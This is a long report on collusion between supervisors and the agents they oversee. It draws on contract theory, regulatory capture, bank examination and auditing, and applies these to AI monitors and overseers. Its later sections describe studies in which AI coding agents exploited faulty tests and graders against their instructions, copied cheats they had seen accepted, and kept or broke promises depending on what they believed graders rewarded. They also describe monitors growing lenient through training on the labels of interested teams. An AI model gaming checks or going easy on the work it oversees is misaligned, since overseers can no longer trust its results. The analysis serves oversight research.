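| Situation | Effort asked of an unproductive agent without proof | Value of hiding proof | Reward for proof | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
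| No supervisor | 80 | – | – | 152 |
| Honest supervisor | 80 | 14 | 0 | 156 |
| Collusion possible, half of each transfer lost | 70 | 12 | 6 | 154.4 |
| Collusion possible, nothing lost | 60 | 10 | 10 | 153 |

An honest supervisor adds 4 to average profit. If the supervisor and agent can collude without losing any of the money they transfer, the gain falls to 1, and all of it comes from proof of low productivity. If the supervisor's base wage is 2, the principal should hire the supervisor when half of each transfer is lost, but not when none of it is.

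Nobody pays a bribe in any of these cases, because the principal has spent money and given up output to make bribes pointless. An outsider who found no bribes might conclude that collusion was not a problem. Laffont and Tirole compare visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg, and the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it to the larger part below. Their main prediction is that a Congress worried about capture will give firms weaker incentives to cut costs, because a firm that keeps less of its savings has less reason to hide them.

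They also found that the influence of opposing groups on an overseer need not cancel out, because both can gain when it hides information. Suppose local residents suffer from the firm's pollution. When Congress has no proof of the firm's costs, it orders less output from an inefficient firm, which reduces pollution. The residents therefore want the agency to hide proof that the firm is inefficient, while the firm wants the agency to hide proof of efficiency. In the model, a better-organised residents' group raises the firm's profit. Consumers, who want more output, have no influence over the agency because they gain when it tells the truth. The result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down, but it suggests that a principal who gives a second group influence over the overseer should check whether that group gains from disclosure.

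### Paying for honesty with bounties, fines and outsiders

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) applies the same approach to auditors. Shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. The best contract may have shareholders send in external auditors at random. Sending them one time in five costs a fifth as much on average as sending them every time, and the manager still can't count on getting an auditor who will collude.

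Heavier punishment for the manager can help shareholders, but it also raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay the auditor. Suppose hiding the truth is worth 18 to the manager and exposure also brings a fine of 30. The manager will pay up to 48 for the auditor's silence, so the shareholders must offer the auditor more for the truth. Kofman and Lawarree found that auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, but that the harshest possible punishment is not the best one.

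A principal could match the largest possible bribe with a reward for exposing the agent. In a follow-up, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) point out that this leaves the principal no better off, because the auditor collects everything the agent loses. In the last row of the table, for example, the principal pays a reward of 10 for proof that saves it 10. A higher reward would create a new problem, because the auditor and agent could profit from an exposure together. If the reward were 25 and exposure cost the agent 18, they would gain 7 between them at the principal's expense. Kofman and Lawarrée also study adding a second auditor who can expose the first, and keeping secret which auditor is which.

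The agent may also pay the supervisor not to look. This can't happen in Tirole's model, where the supervisor receives information without having to look for it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility and a cost of supervision. They found that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. The danger is presumably greater when a thorough check is slow and usually finds nothing, because a supervisor who didn't look can truthfully report that nothing turned up.

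### When the supervisor can invent the report

All the results since the workshop example rely on evidence that the supervisor can hide but not forge. The engineer's count of faulty parts was soft information, which the principal had to trust. With soft information, the supervisor and agent can agree on whichever report pays them most, so the supervisor becomes useless. Whether evidence can be forged also affects how much auditing the principal should buy. *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) showed that the frequency of audits makes no difference when colluding auditors can only conceal evidence, but that both frequency and accuracy help the principal if they can falsify it.

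Tirole's conclusion that soft reports are worthless assumes that the supervisor and agent share everything they know. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) drops this assumption. In its model, the agent knows whether its costs are low or high, while the supervisor has only a clue, which the agent also sees but the principal doesn't. Before they can agree on a false report, the supervisor has to get the agent to reveal its true costs, and a low-cost agent will do so only if paid. This payment makes some false reports unprofitable.

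The principal can use the friction by making the supervisor bet on the clue. Suppose the clue indicates an 80% chance that the agent has low costs. A supervisor who reports it receives 4 if the agent has low costs and pays 16 if not, so the bet is worth nothing on average (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). The supervisor would like to avoid paying the 16 by promising the agent in advance to hide the clue whenever the agent claims high costs. But the promise makes that claim more attractive to a low-cost agent, who now wants 4 more to tell the truth. The promise saves 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 on average and costs 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the supervisor gains nothing from it.

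With a risk-neutral supervisor, the principal does as well as if it had seen the clue itself. A risk-averse supervisor wants compensation for bearing the risk, so the report is worth less to the principal as the supervisor's risk aversion increases.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that the principal does best with a supervisor who knows something, but not everything, about the agent's costs. If the clue reveals nothing, the supervisor's report is useless. If it reveals the costs exactly, the supervisor no longer has to pay the agent to be candid, so the two act as one party and the report is again useless.

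*Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) studies an agent who hides its effort and a supervisor who can cover for the agent or demand money from it by threatening a false bad report. If the supervisor arrives after the work is done, the report is worthless. A supervisor appointed before the work starts can be useful, even though nothing in the report can be verified. The principal pays both of them when a public sign of success appears, so the supervisor wants the agent to work hard and promises fair reports to encourage it. This works only if the supervisor can keep that promise and the public sign tracks real effort. If the sign were a proxy score, both would gain from any error in the target that raised the score, as a coding model and its reviewer do when a developer rewards them together for passing tests.

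### A supervisor who already shares the agent's interest

In most of these models, the supervisor doesn't care what happens to the agent and covers up only for payment. Tirole read the silence of Crozier's foremen as a sign of side transfers, but they may have kept quiet because they liked their workers. The following calculation, which is original to this report, accounts for both payment and sympathy to find the reward a supervisor needs to report truthfully.

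Suppose concealment is worth B to the agent. The agent hands over an amount t, between 0 and B, and keeps B − t. The supervisor values each unit that the agent keeps at a, and each unit that the agent pays across at k. Concealment is then worth

a(B − t) + kt = aB + (k − a)t

to the supervisor. If k is larger than a, this is greatest when the agent hands over everything, and it equals kB. If a is larger than k, it is greatest when the agent hands over nothing, and it equals aB. The supervisor will always tell the truth only if the reward R for doing so satisfies

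R ≥ B × max(a, k).

With a = 0, this is Laffont and Tirole's result, where k is 1/(1 + λ).

Take B = 10 and k = 0.5, and compare a supervisor who cares a little about the agent (a = 0.2) with one who cares a lot (a = 0.8).

| | Reward needed if the agent can pay | Reward needed if the agent can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| a = 0.8 | 8 | 8 |

Blocking transfers cuts the reward needed to get a truthful report from the first supervisor by more than half, but has no effect on the reward the second needs. Most familiar precautions against collusion, such as bans on gifts and limits on private contact, work by lowering k, so they don't affect a supervisor who would have kept quiet without being paid. An investigator looking for side transfers in that case would find none.

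The supervisor may also care about the principal. If concealment costs the principal L, and the supervisor values each unit of that loss at c, the reward can fall by cL. With a = 0.8, L = 20 and c = 0.3, it falls from 8 to 2. A supervisor who shares much of the agent's interest may therefore need only a small reward to stay honest, if they also care enough about the principal's losses. Full alignment with the principal is not always best, however. Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis (2017), in *Relational incentive contracts with collusion*, model supervisors who manage agents through informal agreements and may take kickbacks from them. In their model, the principal does best with a supervisor whose interests only partly match its own.

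Published models of lenient supervisors support the part of the formula that involves a. In *Optimal Contracts for Lenient Supervisors*, Giebe and Gürtler (2008) assume that a supervisor's satisfaction equals their own wage plus λ times the agent's satisfaction, and they rule out side transfers. (This λ measures sympathy, unlike Laffont and Tirole's.) If a good report earns the agent a bonus b, the supervisor is willing to tell the truth only when a bad report pays the supervisor λb more than a good one. This extra pay matches aB in the formula, with λ for a and b for B.

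When the principal knows λ, the solution is cheap. The supervisor would receive the extra pay only after a bad report. Since the agent expects an honest report, the agent does the work, so there is no bad report and the extra pay isn't owed. But in the evidence models, the principal pays whenever the supervisor finds proof against the agent.

The problem is harder when the principal doesn't know how lenient the supervisor is. Giebe and Gürtler found that the best response may be to pay the supervisor a flat wage and accept the leniency. Suppose the agent's effort costs 10, and a quarter of supervisors don't care about the agent and report truthfully, while the rest approve everything. The principal offers the agent a bonus of 40 for a good report and charges 30 up front. An agent who works gets 40 − 30 − 10 = 0. One who shirks still gets a good report three quarters of the time, for an average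 of 0.75 × 40 − 30 = 0. Working is no worse than shirking, so the agent works, even though most supervisors would never report a failure.

This relies on charging the agent in advance. If the principal can't, it pays the full 40 for work that costs 10. It could instead reward supervisors for reporting failure, by enough to keep the lenient ones honest. With λ = 0.8 for the lenient supervisors, the average cost falls to about 12.7. But the selfish quarter of supervisors then report failure every time to collect the reward. These reports are soft, so nothing stops a supervisor from inventing a failure. The formula for R above assumes hard evidence. Without it, a reward large enough to overcome sympathy may also produce false accusations.

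### From wages to training rewards

These contract models were written about people and firms, and some of their conclusions apply more readily to AI than others. An AI overseer's closest equivalent to a wage is the reward it receives in training.

An input that crashes a program is hard information, because the developer can run the program and watch it crash. A log entry showing that an agent opened a file of hidden test answers is also hard information, provided that the overseer couldn't have edited the log. A score of 3 out of 10 is soft information. Rewarding an overseer for low scores gives it a reason to invent faults, and rewarding it for working demonstrations of faults carries much less of that risk. The drawback is that the overseer learns to look for faults that are easy to demonstrate, rather than faults such as misleading advice, which rarely come with anything the developer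 can rerun.

A developer can also apply Laffont and Tirole's advice to lower the stakes. The stake here is B, the difference that the overseer's approval makes to the overseen model's training reward. The developer can lower B by giving the overseer's verdict less weight. The overseen model then has less to gain from a lenient overseer, but it also learns less from an honest one, much as the firm in Laffont and Tirole's analysis has less reason to cut its costs.

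The cost of rewarding a supervisor for honesty doesn't carry over well to AI training. Tirole's principal has to pay the supervisor's reward in money, plus extra for the risk. In training, the developer chooses the reward, and a reward of 8 costs no more than a reward of 2. The model can't turn down the contract, and it has no obvious equivalent of a base wage to protect. If cost were the only obstacle, developers could stop the supervisor from covering for the agent by setting R very high.

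A training reward also works differently from a wage. A wage motivates the supervisor because he expects to receive it, while a training reward changes the model's habits and has no further effect once training ends. An overseer that is no longer being trained is like a supervisor on a flat wage, since nothing it reports affects what it gets. In Tirole's model, a flat wage is enough to keep the supervisor honest as long as nobody can make side transfers. For a language model, it means only that the verdict depends on the habits learned in training. If the model learned to report faults when it believed that a grader wanted them reported, it may stop when it believes otherwise. The late-stage o3 model that Højmark and colleagues tested did something similar when it kept or broke its promises according to what it thought the grader rewarded.

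Side transfers also work differently between AI models. One language model can't offer another a job, and an overseer that starts every session with no memory of the last can't ask for a past favour to be returned. Tirole argued that long relationships help sustain coalitions, and that organisations use outside consultants and rotate their officials partly for this reason. Starting a fresh copy of the overseer for each task is close to the most extreme form of rotation. Models could still trade favours if they graded each other in turn or shared a memory that lasted from one task to the next. Otherwise, k is probably low for most AI overseers today.

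That makes *a* the more important number. A joint reward sets *a* to 1 by design, without any message passing between the two models, so monitoring their communication for signs of a deal would not help. Without a joint reward, nobody sets *a* deliberately, and it depends on how the overseer happens to regard the model it is checking.

The finding by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues is less reassuring for developers who use copies of one model as both overseer and overseen. In their economic model, soft reports kept some value because the supervisor had to pay to learn what the agent knew. A copy that sees the same context as the overseen model may be able to work out most of what that model knows without any bargaining, which is close to the case where the report is worthless. The comparison is loose, since the two copies would also need a reason to act together. Still, it suggests giving the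 overseer some information that the overseen model lacks, such as the result of a test that only the overseer has run.

Unlike Tirole's principal, developers can run the same case again with a single detail changed. They could estimate a, how much the author's fate matters to the overseer, by showing the overseer identical faulty work many times. In half the runs, the overseer would read that a rejection has no consequences for the author, and in the other half that it leads to the author's retraining or withdrawal. The difference in approval rates would provide the estimate. This test would differ from Anthropic's test for favouritism towards Claude, which changed the transcript's supposed author rather than what the author stood to lose.

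## How overseers come to share the interests of those they oversee

Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. An overseer's sympathy for them can grow over time, although contract models usually treat it as fixed. An inspector who was strict in the first year may be lenient by the tenth without ever taking a payment.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote an early description of a regulator coming to share its industry's views. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney wrote that the courts had left the commission with little power and that its existence satisfied the public's demand for supervision. He predicted that the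 older it grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

### Routes to capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained capture by asking who finds it worthwhile to organise. Suppose a rule would earn each of ten firms an extra $1 million a year and cost each of ten million customers $2. Together, the customers would lose twice what the firms gain. But it makes sense for a firm to spend much of its million on lobbying, while few customers would give up an afternoon to save $2. The politicians who write the rule and choose the regulator therefore hear mostly from the firms, which can offer them money and votes.

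Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher where farms had more trucks, and where railroads carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Such pressure can succeed even if the regulator's own views never change, because it works through the rules, the budget and the people at the top.

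Regulators also depend on the industry for information. Suppose a bank has 100 large loans, 20 of them going bad, and an examiner has time to read ten files. Ten files drawn at random would include at least one bad loan about 90% of the time. If the bank suggests which ten to read, it can pick only good loans without falsifying any documents. An examiner who works this way for years will sincerely believe that the bank is sound.

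Career prospects can also align an overseer's interests with those of the overseen. Much of what a bank examiner knows is useful mainly to banks, which often pay better than the government. An examiner who expects to look for a job one day therefore has a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult, even if no bank has offered anything. Laffont and Tirole counted such prospects among the favours that a firm can use in place of bribes.

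The legal scholar James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that an industry can also win regulators over without any material gain to them, by shaping how they see the world. ProMarket summarises three mechanisms he describes. Regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they regard as members of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know socially. Kwak argues that in the years before the 2008 crisis, the financial sector gained the cooperation of federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. A ban on gifts or a waiting period before taking a job in the industry would do little about this, since the regulators believed they were doing their duty.

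### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss think observers diagnose capture far too readily. Olney's letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, though scholars and politicians have long cited it as evidence that industry captured even the first national regulators. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The police would have good reason to question the son, but a jury couldn't convict him on the argument alone.

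Carpenter and Moss have a similar complaint about the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton dust standard once they had complied with it. He presumed that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss point out that a rule can also survive because the American system makes any rule hard to change, or because the public likes it.

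In his chapter of the book, Carpenter sets a three-part standard. The accuser should say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could disprove. They should also show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they should show that the industry deliberately sought the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

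Much of what Kwak describes might fail the last part, because people can grow alike without anyone intending it. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that the effect is hard to identify, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and nobody collects data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Kwak's earlier post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), names ideology as the hardest explanation to rule out. A regulator may favour light rules because of friends at the banks, or may simply believe in light rules.

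To decide how far to trust an overseer, a principal only needs to find out whether the overseer is too lenient. The principal needs to know why only when choosing a remedy.

### Bank examiners

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with its staff, described examiners who were afraid to speak up, a search for consensus that weakened their findings, and too much deference to the banks. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." In 2014, former employees made further complaints, and a senator said at a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) that the New York Fed seemed to be "back to business as usual".

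This is good evidence of how the job felt to the people doing it, but it doesn't meet Carpenter's standard because it doesn't show how differently a less deferential examiner would have rated the same banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how state and federal examiners rate the same banks. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. The schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing, so neither side should systematically arrive in worse years. Both use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the most troubled, and only banks rated 1 or 2 are in the rotation.

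Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when it was the federal examiners' turn, but their lending grew at about the same rate under both.

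Banks that federal examiners had rated more severely than state examiners had were more likely to get into serious trouble later, which suggests that the federal examiners were not simply too harsh. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two ratings raised the likelihood by about 40%. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues note that the best number of troubled banks is above zero, because an economy needs banks to take some risks, and they don't claim to know what that number is.

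Local economic conditions explained more of the gap than any other factor. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% larger. State examiners seem to have been lenient with banks when strictness would have deprived their neighbours of jobs and credit, which was also when the banks most needed a strict examination. In the terms of the contract models, the state examiners cared about what happened to the agent without being paid to.

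Lack of skill also seems to have contributed. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners and in states with more experienced examiners. It was also smaller for publicly traded banks. Share prices and bond ratings give examiners outside information about these banks, so this result fits the idea that depending on a bank's own information makes examiners lenient. But private banks are also more likely to have local owners, so sympathy could explain the same result.

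Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were trading lenience for jobs. They used online CVs to estimate how many examiners in each state had moved to the financial sector, and found that states with more such moves were stricter. Measures of general corruption in a state didn't predict the gap either. This interpretation differed from an earlier version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), whose abstract listed capture by industry as a possible explanation for some of the differences between states.

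The study also bears on rotation, a common precaution against overseers growing too close to the people they oversee. State and federal examiners had supervised these banks together before they began to alternate. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks that switched to alternating supervision got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less equity than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Rotation made supervision weaker here because every second turn went to the more lenient agency. Replacing an examiner who has befriended a bank doesn't make supervision stricter if the new examiner is just as sympathetic to the bank.

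### Expertise and deserved lenience

Banks may hire former examiners for their knowledge rather than to repay favours, an explanation economists call "regulatory schooling". In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared job moves with enforcement across US states. More people joined regulation when enforcement was intense, but more also left, presumably because banks under pressure want people who understand the rules. If examiners earned their jobs by being lenient, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was weak.

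There is a risk under this explanation too, because examiners whose expertise is worth money have a reason to favor complicated rules. Still, PBS reported that Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study, thought closing the revolving door between agencies and industry would be devastating for the agencies, which already struggle to keep skilled people.

Investors seem to value former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms' hiring from 2001 to 2015, when the number of top executives with regulatory experience rose by 24% per firm. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares beat the rest of its industry by 0.6% on average. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. But shareholders could value a former regulator for knowing the rules or for having friends at the agency, and we can't infer which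 from the share price alone.

Lenience can also be correct. A bank with bad loans in a recession may recover if the examiner gives it another year, and a downgrade can raise what it pays for deposit insurance when it is already weak. A state examiner who knows the town may judge the bank's chances better than a federal one. But the banks that state examiners rated more leniently went on to have troubles, which suggests that better judgment was not the usual reason for the lenience, though it may have been in some cases.

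### Congress and a president of its own party

An overseer may start out with the same goals as those it oversees. The framers of the US Constitution, by contrast, expected Congress and the president to guard their powers against each other. James Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."

*Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Levinson and Pildes, 2006) argues that political parties soon undermined the plan for Congress and the president to check each other. Members of Congress gain little personally when Congress becomes stronger, but they gain a good deal when a president of their own party succeeds, because voters tend to reward or punish the party as a whole. If one party holds both branches, the majority in Congress keeps all its formal powers, including the power to demand documents and call witnesses, but has little reason to use them to expose the president's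 failures.

Political scientists have disputed whether Congress investigates its own side less. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) looked at investigations after the Second World War that stayed on the front page for weeks, and found them about as common under one-party control as under divided control. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz's *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008) challenged this, using a broader measure to show that Congress investigated more when the other party held the presidency. Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016) extended the count back to 1898 and found a strong effect of party control in the House and a much weaker one in the Senate.

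The counts don't show how many investigations there should have been. A hostile Congress may investigate things that don't deserve it, and a friendly one may settle some problems in private. But if the number changes when only the party in charge has changed, it is a poor guide to how well the president is behaving. Likewise, a falling rejection rate is a poor guide to how well an AI model is behaving when the model and its judge share a score.

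One remedy Levinson and Pildes discuss is giving the opposition powers of oversight. In Germany, for example, a quarter of parliament's members can force it to open an inquiry.

### Capture in a chain of AI models

A model has no career to protect and no neighbours who will lose their jobs, but the people who build and adjust it have both, so some forms of capture can still occur through them. Stigler's reasoning also applies inside a company. If a monitor delays a product, most of the burden falls on one team, which then has a strong reason to ask for a higher alarm threshold. The benefits of a stricter monitor are spread across users who don't know it exists.

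The product team may also supply the labels used to train the monitor to recognize faults. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and breaks a rule in 20 of them. The monitor flags 60 tasks, including 15 of the 20 violations. The team reviews the flags and correctly dismisses the 45 false alarms. It also dismisses 6 of the real violations because the agent completed those tasks without causing harm. The developer then retrains the monitor on these labels.

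If the monitor learns the product team's labels perfectly, it will flag only 9 of the next 1,000 similar tasks, and the team will agree with every flag. The share of alarms that the team labels useful will rise from 15% to 100%, but the share of real violations that the monitor catches will fall from 75% to 45%. Nobody will have lied, but the monitor will have learned to classify the agent's work as the product team does.

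As in banking, the lenience may instead reflect expertise. The team knows its product, and some of the 6 dismissals may have been right. A developer could test this much as Agarwal and colleagues did, by randomly assigning flags to the team or to people with no stake in the product and comparing how often each group dismisses them. If the team dismisses more flags as a release date approaches and the other group doesn't, the team's lenience probably has more to do with the deadline than with expertise.

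Human reviewers can also drift toward approval because they are tired, and training can reinforce this drift. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could happen in a loop, though they haven't measured it. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the model on it. The model learns to write confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier for the next reviewer to approve without thinking. The reviewer has no sympathy for the model and nothing to gain, but the result is much the same as capture.

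Developers can track how long reviewers take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex, reviewers have probably stopped paying attention. Developers can also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. Anyone who benefits when the agent's work passes should not review it.

### Agents that copy accepted cheating

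A lax check can also lower the standards of the agents that see its verdicts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

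When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The label came from an automatic check that accepted any code passing the visible tests. Explaining this check to agents also increased cheating. Among agents working alone with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given that sentence.

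Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. In another, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before any approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

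Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and some cited an acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid had planted one cheater. Cheating spread without any labels, and the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

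Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also arise on its own. Google DeepMind set 100 of its Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one found a way to exploit the grader. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the trick spread in 27 minutes and that 14% of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it. About a quarter reported the cheating, but Vaid notes that they lacked the tools to stop it.

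The agents in these studies were doing the work rather than overseeing it, and the one AI reviewer whose verdicts Vaid tested stayed strict. So the results don't show that an AI overseer will lower its standard after seeing others approve bad work. But they give developers reason to test for this before letting a judge read earlier verdicts, especially if the judge is built on a model that copies cheats it has seen accepted.

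Memory seems to strongly affect whether agents cheat. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. This is another reason to start a fresh copy of a monitor for every task.

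If training has already changed the monitor's standard, a fresh copy won't help because it will have the same standard. Unlike banks, developers can keep a version of the monitor from before the product team's labels changed it, run both versions on the same tasks, and ask someone outside the team to judge the cases that only the old version flags.

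## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

Unlike bank examiners, who may grow lenient but aren't hired by the banks, auditors are hired by the companies whose accounts they check. US law requires every company with publicly traded shares to have an outside accounting firm review its financial reports, and the company pays for the review. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* describes such auditors as "hired, paid, and even fired by the organizations that they audit". In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, shareholders decided which auditor to send in, but real shareholders and lenders have much less say in who the auditor is, even though they rely on the auditor's opinion.

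### Finding a fault and reporting it

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from 2014, rates an audit by how much assurance it gives that the financial reports are good. DeAngelo's is more useful here because it separates skill from independence:

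audit quality = P(finds the fault) × P(reports it, once found).

Suppose auditor A knows the industry well and finds 90% of serious faults, but depends on the client for much of its income and reports only half of what it finds. Its audit quality is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. Auditor B finds only 60% of serious faults but reports 90% of those, so its audit quality is 54%. If 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious fault in their accounts, A will let 55 of them through and B 46. Investors who picked the more skilled auditor would be worse off. More training wouldn't solve A's problem, since even finding every serious fault would raise its audit quality only to 50%.

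An auditor can have a high average reporting rate and still leave out the faults that matter. If the client doesn't mind correcting 80 of every 100 faults, the auditor can report those 80, omit the other 20, and have a reporting rate of 80%.

### Auditors who calculate

Economists usually assume that auditors who stay silent do so by choice. Suppose an auditor has found a fault. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, and the client is worth $2 million in future fees, so reporting costs $600,000 on average. Staying silent carries a 2% chance of exposure, which would bring a $20 million penalty, so silence costs $400,000 on average and the auditor stays silent. If the penalty were $40 million, silence would cost $800,000 on average and the auditor would report the fault.

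The first part of this calculation has some support. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite studies showing that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. On the other side of the calculation, penalties are far from certain. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misreported accounts, or 17%. It was less likely to charge the largest audit firms. Some of the auditors may have done nothing wrong, and the largest firms may do better work, so the SEC isn't necessarily charging too few.

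Large firms depend less on any single client, but Moore and colleagues found the research inconclusive on whether this helps them resist pressure. They point out that an individual partner's career can depend heavily on one account even when the firm's survival doesn't. Firms also risked losing more than audit fees. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, often sold to the companies they audited. When the SEC considered restricting this, Enron's chairman wrote a letter defending the company's arrangement with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as valuable to investors. Andersen's lead audit partner for Enron had drafted the letter. Researchers still disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased audits in general.

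Some clients want a strict auditor, perhaps because their investors trust a lenient one's approval less. Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that companies prefer auditors that do well in inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise US audit firms.

### Auditors who don't know they are biased

Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is the exception. In their account, which they call moral seduction, most auditors who favour a client sincerely believe they are being fair. Accounting rules leave plenty of room for judgment, and people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it.

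The bias can also build up over time. One year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. The next year, the client breaks the rules slightly, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up the violations together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

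Three later experiments tested part of the theory. In the first, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

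This is a modest difference, but the auditors had no real client, earned nothing by pleasing one and did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They were probably also on their guard, because they had recently moved from Andersen after its collapse and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The experiment also bears on the 2006 paper's proposal that auditors make their own assessments instead of approving or rejecting the client's. Some of the 139 auditors worked out their own figure before judging the company's, and others did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference to how often they approved.

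The second experiment tested whether people could set a bias aside when paid to do so. The 112 participants, recruited through newspapers and campus flyers, worked in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, each with an agent who advised on its value. All four read the same information. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by eight professors. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

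The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. On average, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these amounts account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups' estimates.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat fee, some shared in their principal's gains, and some could receive future business if their principal chose. These differences did not significantly affect the agents' private estimates, but they did change what agents told their principals. Agents hoping for future business endorsed the principal's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups. Two thirds of the changes they suggested made the valuation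 more extreme.

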